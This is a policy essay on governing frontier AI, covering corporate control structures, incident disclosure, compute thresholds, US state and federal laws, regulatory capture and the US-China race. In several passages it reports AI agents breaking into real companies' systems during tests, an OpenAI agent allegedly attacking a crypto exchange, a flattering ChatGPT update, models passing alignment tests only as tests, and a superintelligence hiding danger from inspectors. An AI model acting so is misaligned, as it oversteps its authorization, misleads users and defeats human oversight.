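Anthropic designed its structure with a similar worry about investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas* (Fortune, 2026) reports on the company's October disclosure, made shortly before it sold shares to the public. The seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except those board seats. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would not reduce that vote. The founders' control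 ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to move faster, but it also means that hardly anyone can correct the founders if they go wrong. The trust could formally do so by choosing directors willing to dismiss Amodei. Its power to choose directors has no end date, though the company can amend it. But Anthropic's staff also own valuable shares and could threaten to leave together, the same threat that defeated OpenAI's board.

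The other leading developers have even weaker safety oversight. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Both arrangements date from before anyone was close to building superintelligence, and neither gives a body with a safety mission authority over the people in charge.

### What outsiders know

Anthropic found Claude's four break-ins by searching its own files. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed some other tests that also had internet access, including one in which Claude had broken into real systems in January. Anthropic discovered that case in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Two of the companies whose systems Claude had entered did not know until Anthropic told them. Probably nobody else would have found out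 if Anthropic had not searched or had not disclosed what it found.

Outsiders rarely discover a model's unsanctioned actions, because they see only its effects on the rest of the world and usually cannot tell whose model caused them. But the AI Security Institute found and published unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of its own tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. Transluce, an independent research group, also said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this when he reported it.

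AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access to their systems. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether agents inside the companies might go rogue. In October Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still remove confidential information, but METR may tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing information.

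*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them are friends with staff at AI companies, and Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because Anthropic can release a model even after METR tells the public it is dangerous.

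Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on tests. Companies also seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. These problems would remain even if METR had a bank supervisor's powers. A government inspector would face them too, but could at least order every developer to produce the same evidence in the same form.

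Anthropic and OpenAI look bad partly because they searched for their own failures and published what they found. A developer that never searched its files would have nothing to report, so anyone using published incidents to choose the most trustworthy developer might pick the one that had looked least.

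## Could regulators write workable rules and enforce them in time?

A law could make every developer search its records for failures and report them, so that honest companies would no longer look worse than careless ones. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write useful rules for AI. In May 2003 he said that no supporter of regulation had met his challenge: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard tried to meet it three days later, and events have since tested much of his answer.

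### Hibbard's draft regulation

Hibbard's rule required any machine that could learn and perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial value. He wanted *N* low enough that no machine below it could be far more intelligent than a human, but high enough to leave weather forecasting unregulated. Based on the opinions of various experts, he guessed 10¹⁵, which was 25 times the speed of the big computing centre he gave as an example (4 × 10¹³). Owners of harmless learning machines above the limit could apply for exemptions.

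He described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, and it would have enough money to attract designers who might otherwise join an illegal one. In the milder version, private projects could get licences. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that their project complied.

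The police would search for illegal projects by looking for their computers and staff. Chips were easy to buy, but few factories could make them, so manufacturers could build in a check that made powerful chips stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Informers would help too, because ambitious projects need a lot of staff, who take bribes and fall out with each other. An international body like the nuclear inspectorate would coordinate inspections between countries. Hibbard admitted that no plan could cover every case, such as Saddam Hussein spending truckloads of cash on a million PlayStations and building an AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

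### Compute thresholds then and now

Hibbard's limit is the most outdated. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so his limit would now apply to a single chip. He also suggested keeping chips faster than about 10¹² operations per second off the open market and expected chips to stop improving at around that speed, but many ordinary smartphones are now faster.

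Recent laws use a compute threshold, a total number of training operations above which special rules apply to an AI system. In California and New York the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. One chip running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 11,600 such chips running at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

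This kind of threshold is easy to apply. An official can estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run, without understanding the model, and nobody trains on that scale by accident. It also has a narrower purpose than Hibbard's limit, since it only determines which companies have legal duties.

But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would let officials raise its thresholds, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no power to lower them.

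Many of these laws also have a revenue test, which leaves a gap. New York's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that kept to such a plan could build superintelligence without having to publish a safety framework.

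### Why the happiness rule would fail

In a passage that Hibbard quoted in his next message, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the rule by drugging people or replacing them with tiny smiling mannequins. An inspector could therefore approve a machine that met every detail of the regulation and later killed everybody.

Something similar happened on a small scale in April 2025. OpenAI changed the training of one of its ChatGPT models to give more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which, like smiles, show that people are pleased but not that the answers were good for them. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

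Yudkowsky also said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. Companies now train all their leading models partly by reinforcement learning, so a broad version of Yudkowsky's ban would have outlawed what is now a standard method. He would probably approve of that result, but few legislators in 2003 would have foreseen it.

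Hibbard's enforcement ideas have held up much better. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips. In 2025 members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips should be able to confirm their location, an idea similar to his inspection certificate. METR's six staff at Anthropic resemble his embedded inspectors, except that Anthropic invited them and can remove them.

These ideas lasted because they depend on factories, buildings and staff, which change slowly, whereas the happiness rule depended on a theory of how to build a mind. Rules about process, such as whom a company must let in and whom it must convince, can therefore outlast rules about design. Process rules only partly avoid Yudkowsky's old complaint that courts cannot tell good engineering from an imitation of it, because an inspector with full access still needs some way to recognise a dangerous model.

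### What the law now demands

| Law | In force | What it reveals | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Companies' safety frameworks, and critical incidents within 15 days | A large developer ignoring its own framework, through fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same, plus the findings of yearly independent audits from 2028 | The same |
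| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Risk assessments and serious incidents, to the European Commission | The sale of a dangerous model in Europe |

California's law improves on the voluntary promises that companies softened when those promises became burdensome. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The company may still weaken its framework, but it must publish and explain the change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But none of the three state laws requires a company to get a licence before it releases a model, so no state official can hold a model back as Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide.

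New York's legislature initially passed a stronger bill. It prohibited deployments that pose a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's summary, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page sets out the replacement, whose stated aim is transparency. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

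The final text also narrowed the definition of a safety incident. Under the earlier text, a model acting on its own without a user's request could count, but now losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the same condition applies to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a similar escape in 2027 might not be reportable. It would count if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue about that for months.

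The public may not hear about the incidents that companies do report, because New York has exempted the reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The exemption lets a company warn officials without telling rivals how advanced its research is, but voters can't punish a government for ignoring a warning they never saw. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, points out that citizens can't sue under the Act either; only the attorney general can enforce it.

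The EU has more power. Its rules for the most powerful models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the dates for the most powerful models. The larger weakness is that the Act covers only models on the European market. It would mostly not apply to an American company that kept its best model in the United States and used it to build a better one.

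New York's law does cover some of this internal use. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California has a similar rule. These summaries could be the most useful documents a regulator receives, but they cover only what the company has chosen to assess.

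### Washington's improvised controls

No federal statute limits what an AI company may build. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a review in which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The review is voluntary, and the order rules out treating it as a licence, according to the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The test for which models the review covers is secret, and no single official is in charge. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review also exempts open models, which anyone can download. The White House finalised the framework for the review in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

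In practice the government can be much more forceful. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after releasing them, because the Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order did not specify the security concern. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). Later that month, OpenAI had to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials approved one at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

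The government can act quickly, at least sometimes, since it was able to take a model off the market in three days. But it acted without a public standard or a duty to give reasons. The order also restricted only who could use the two models and did not stop Anthropic from training their successors.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would write such powers into law. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full 45 days of a provisional order, and wilful violations would be crimes. The Act's procedure would be the only way for any federal official to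 restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act would cover what companies do internally before releasing a model, which is necessary if the danger comes before release. But the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas the 1938 drug law required the company to satisfy the official. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the company could therefore proceed under the FRONTIER Act, though the rule Kelsey applied to drugs would keep the model off the market.

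The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed private verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement depends on how much danger people are willing to accept, and Dahl thought experts had no special ability to answer that kind of question. The company would choose and presumably pay its verifier, much as Boeing employed the people who certified its aircraft. The sponsors seem to have seen this problem, since the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

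In exchange, the bill would override the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress has argued over overriding state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on them, and that December Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compares a June 2026 draft with the state laws. According to ArcaMax, that draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. But the Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had their own draft by September, which included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models and would also override state laws.

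A single national law would be easier to follow and could be stronger than anything a state has passed. But an online critique, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warns that the FRONTIER Act would replace three named laws with federal rules that might not survive in court. The bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, so employees could report a danger to the government but might lose their jobs for it. The bill went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto either.

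### Do officials know enough?

Yudkowsky's worry about ignorant legislators had a lot of truth in it until recently. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online supplement to his book with Soares, describes policymakers in Washington who assumed the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry assumed regulation would fix the problem. It also cites an adviser who said in June 2025 that most of Congress did not believe the companies were really working on superintelligence. A year later, members were drafting emergency powers to stop a model that escapes its developer's control.

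It is easier to write a regulator's powers into law than to hire the staff to use them. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the world's best government tester of AI. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff, and its own tests found the unsanctioned behaviour of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. But it has no legal power to demand a model or block one, so it depends on companies for access. The American testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements and has roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget.

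New York has the reverse problem. Its new oversight office has legal powers but announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. In November, the attorney general added a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Anthropic, by comparison, moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work after one summer's incidents.

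Officials do not need to match that. Kelsey saw that the evidence for thalidomide's safety was thin, even though she could not have invented the drug. A few dozen good reviewers could do the same for AI. METR, a small organization, has already found serious gaps in Anthropic's reports. The reviewers would need salaries competitive with the companies' and the right to see any information they request.

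### How long does a law take?

According to AGORA, a legislator proposed the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and it became law on 19 December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, nearly 22 months after the proposal. When the bill was proposed, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4.5. Between late June and November 2026, the company went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it will have grown nearly seventyfold over those 22 months.

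A federal law could take longer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a plan to slow AI development, and a reader who commented on it estimated that getting from a bill to an enforceable rule would take four to six years. After the law passed, an agency would need money and staff, writing the rule could take another 12 to 24 months, and lawsuits would follow. The group's own median forecasts for when AI would fully automate coding ranged from 2027 to 2030.

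Another reader replied that Congress can pass laws within days in an emergency, and cited the responses to the September 11 attacks, the financial crisis and Covid-19. That is true, but those laws mostly gave money or powers to agencies that already existed. An AI agency with no staff could do little with emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would set a 180-day limit for its main rules, so it would be faster than the pessimistic estimate if Congress passed it and courts let it stand. The sensible course is to draft the law and hire the inspectors before an emergency, even if Congress won't grant the powers until one comes.

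### Money, voters and capture

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. AI companies and their investors tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

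The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave heavily. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

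Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't look like a vote for leaving the companies alone.

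After that the industry became cautious. Just before the November election, only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. The largest late expenditure was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

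These results are encouraging for democratic regulation, though they don't rule out capture. Companies have other ways to influence the law, and New York weakened its bill without anyone losing an election. Money can also buy influence with winners in safe seats, where Leading the Future spent most of its money in the autumn. Companies that support regulation may also do so out of self-interest. According to 高, each large company favours a plan that suits its business. OpenAI wants one national law in place of many state ones, Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia resist early limits on open models. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, which would cost it less than it would cost a rival with weaker safety work.

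That does not make Anthropic's proposal wrong. An unregulated lead developer has no need to capture a regulator, because it already makes its own rules. Journalists, courts or a new government can hold even a partly captured regulator to its public duties.

The larger failure is that the law does not reflect public opinion. In polls, large majorities of Americans oppose building superhuman AI before anyone can show that it is safe or controllable, but no American legislature has made this a requirement. The laws that have passed require companies to publish their plans and report some of their accidents.

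Part of the reason is that few people vote on the issue. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign. Voters did act on data centres, the part of AI they could see. They sided against them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and Governor Hochul had already ordered a one-year moratorium on building large ones in New York. This is not surprising, since voters reward governments more for disaster relief than for preparedness. A politician can therefore satisfy many people who are angry about AI without doing anything about superintelligence.

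### Making developers prove it

The milder version of Hibbard's plan offers the best answer to Yudkowsky's challenge. A legislature could forbid any company to train a model above a certain size, or use it in-house, until the company has convinced public inspectors that it can control the model. The people who understand the system best would have to explain it, and officials would only have to judge whether the explanation was good enough, so legislators would not need to specify how to build a safe AI. The same law could also reduce political risk by making the company show whom the model will obey.

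Today an honest inspector would have to refuse to approve a superintelligence, since the AI Security Institute knows of no method for ensuring that a model always does what its developer wants. The rule would work as a ban until someone found such a method. Most of the public seems to want roughly such a ban, but a company with billions of dollars invested would press the inspectors to accept weaker evidence, such as good results on tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

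The burden of proof matters most when time is short, because the developer benefits from delay if officials have to make the case for stopping a model. A rule that instead requires the developer to make the case for continuing would keep the model switched off during any delay. Such a rule could work even when AI advances faster than any agency can write reports, as long as it is already in force and the developer obeys it.

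A fast takeoff could still defeat regulation. Inspectors might approve a model that was safe when they examined it, and the model might then improve itself far beyond what they had tested. The whole takeoff could take less than the 15 days California allows for reporting an incident. Even New York's 72 hours could be too long, as could the three days it took to get Anthropic's models offline. Fines and criminal charges would not deter an escaped AI, or a developer that expected to control a superintelligence before the case came to court. Enforcement would then depend on Hibbard's embedded inspectors, and on whether one of them could cut the power without first asking Washington. They would also have to notice the danger in time, and a superintelligent AI trying to keep running would have a strong reason to hide it from them.

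## Would regulation hand the lead to someone less careful?

Inspectors can cut the power only in places that their government controls. People who would rather trust the lead developer therefore object that regulation could make things worse, by holding back a careful company while a careless one overtakes it. The objection has four premises:

1. Rules slow down the developers who obey them.
2. Other developers will not obey.
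3. The gap is small enough for the rules to change who builds superintelligence first.
4. The new winner would be worse than the old one.

All four have to be true of the same rule and the same rival. For example, a light rule might not change who wins, and a strict one might slow only companies that were no more careful than anyone else.

### Which rules cost a developer its lead?

American rules have delayed developers very little so far. A few employees can write a safety framework or report an accident, and the voluntary federal review takes at most 30 days. But a law that made companies prove they could control a model before training it might delay them by years, because nobody can prove that today.

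Other rules would lengthen a lead. A rival that steals a finished model catches up at once, and AI companies have done little to show that they can prevent such theft. A law that forced them to improve their security would cause them some inconvenience, but it would take away the rival's easiest way to catch up. Export controls on chips also lengthen a lead, because they slow only the rival.

The objection also applies to a well-meaning developer that slows down voluntarily. If Dr. Good spends an extra year on testing, Dr. Amoral gains a year, whether conscience or a law prompted the delay. A law would at least slow Dr. Good's domestic rivals as well. So the objection favours trusting the developer only if the developer is better than officials at judging how much of its lead it can safely give up. That is possible, since a company knows its own research best, but intelligence agencies probably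 know more than the company does about China's research.

### Outlaws and foreign governments

Hibbard answered an early version of the objection on 26 May 2003. He argued that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, which would slow them down. He also argued that large companies and government agencies would cooperate, and that the government might start its own safe-AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He put the US defence budget at $400 billion and the federal budget at $2.3 trillion to show how much money the government could draw on.

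He was right that hiding is costly, at least for anyone training a leading model from scratch, because that takes an enormous data centre. Downloadable models weaken his argument, because an outlaw can now start from a model that a Chinese company spent a fortune training, and no government can recall the copies. The AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, warns that the hacking skills of these models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Turning one of these models into a superintelligence would still take a great deal of computing power, unless algorithms improve a lot.

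The government's financial advantage has shrunk. Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, more than the annual defence budget Hibbard cited, though the spending will presumably be spread over several years. This barely weakens his case, because the richest developers are American companies subject to American law.

Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to work together, and that their greater wealth would let them build a safe superintelligence first. The first hope has failed. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first autocratic majority in more than twenty years. Democracies are still richer in total, but China's economy grew from about a seventh of America's in 2003 to nearly two-thirds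 in 2024.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The rules mostly govern what chatbots may say, but a government that can enforce them could also make its developers slow down. Whether it would want to probably depends on what the United States does.

### How far behind is China?

The size of the lead depends on the test. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

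In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model finished above Anthropic's former flagship in a popular ranking and cost 40 percent less. Government testers found a much larger gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models when they measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. The testers also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did about 20 times.

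Sources still disagreed in the autumn about the gap between American and Chinese models. In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports a far larger gap on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Artificial Analysis had just added harder research and software tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. The same Kimi model had come fourth on the old version. Chinese models therefore seem close on familiar tests but further behind on long, difficult work. Performance on such work is probably the better guide to who will build superintelligence first.

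tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that a regulator needs to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress is homegrown, but some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. If American models improved more slowly, these developers would have less to copy.

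Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, both are progressing at the same speed, and the United States then slows to half speed. If China keeps its pace, it catches up in 16 months. If China also slows by a quarter because it has less American work to copy, it catches up in 32 months, and if it slows by half, it never does. Nobody has a good estimate of how much China would slow.

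The US government and American companies are also slowing China directly. On 19 November, Washington began requiring licences for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. China still has a rotating cast of dozens of strong developers, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), so delays at two of them will not stop the rest.

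On this evidence, the United States could probably keep its lead under a rule that delayed its companies by a few months, especially if the chip controls stayed in place. If it alone halted for several years, another country would likely take the lead. This could change quickly. 祁 suspects that American companies are pulling away because their AI is helping to build its successors. If so, each month of delay would set them back more than the one before.

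### Would the new winner be worse?

Chinese developers seem less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was a few months behind American models in ability but far behind in safety. In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The tests did not compare the two countries' safeguards, because the testers had switched off those of the American models to measure their full ability. American developers also let their models break into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so if the objection is right, regulation would replace a somewhat careful winner with a less careful one.

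How careful a developer is affects technical risk only if care can prevent an accident, which MIRI denies for anything like today's methods. The premise that a rival would be worse is more convincing for political risk, because a Chinese superintelligence would probably answer to a government that voters cannot remove. But Bauschard (2026) says in *The Race to What?* that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", because a slightly better model does not give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances.

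*Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Edison got rich, but his early lead did not let his descendants rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. A country two years behind in AI would normally have slightly worse AI, much as it might have slightly less stealthy bombers. A small lead becomes decisive only if an AI improves itself extremely fast, and its makers would then have no time to check that it was still doing what they wanted. The case for racing is therefore strongest in a fast takeoff, which is also when the winner is least likely to control its AI.

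### What would the winning country get?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to build superintelligence threatens the state that wins. For the sake of argument, it accepts race supporters' beliefs that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

The first danger is war. An advantage over China would be decisive only if it could prevent China from retaliating with nuclear weapons. China would therefore have a reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. It might hold back if it did not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and huge data centres are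 hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because slow progress would give rivals time to copy the technology or interfere. But very fast progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI, and a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. The third danger is that power at home would shift towards the few people who control the AI.

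Great powers have been more restrained than you would expect from the paper's argument about war. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States when only the United States had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, and the United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear project. States do attack weaker countries' nuclear programmes, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025. War over a superintelligence project is therefore less likely than the paper implies, but still a serious possibility.

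*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would contradict the text.) If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

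That figure is low only if losing the race is hardly worse than both countries racing. A country that values losing at −100 instead of 0 should hold back only if it is about 93 percent sure that the other will too. Many people who want to race seem to see the stakes this way.

Another example in the paper suggests how a treaty could help even them. Suppose the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. A treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would reverse that decision, even though China might still cheat.

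### The case for staying ahead

The best reply is that only a country with a lead has time to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he also warns that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the United States should not help it during those years. Chip controls would lengthen the American lead, and a domestic slowdown would let American companies use the extra time for safety work. The United States would still be ahead if China signed a treaty and broke it, but would have little left to bargain with if it had stopped first and China then refused to sign.

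This is a convincing argument against stopping alone. It is compatible with much of *The Manhattan Trap*, which accepts that a country can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The main risk is that a government afraid of losing will never consider its lead large enough to let it slow down. Chip controls may also make China less willing to negotiate.

The risk of handing the lead to someone less careful is a weak argument for leaving the lead developer alone, because only a government can control exports or make every domestic company slow down. Amodei himself proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace, partly because Anthropic was winning the race when he called for a slowdown, which would keep Anthropic in front if every company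 slowed equally.

### A halt, a national project, or something else

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rated each on four risks. Both work on governance at MIRI, which favours a halt.

| Option | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments build a shared ability to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
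| The US government races to superintelligence and uses it to stop everyone else | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

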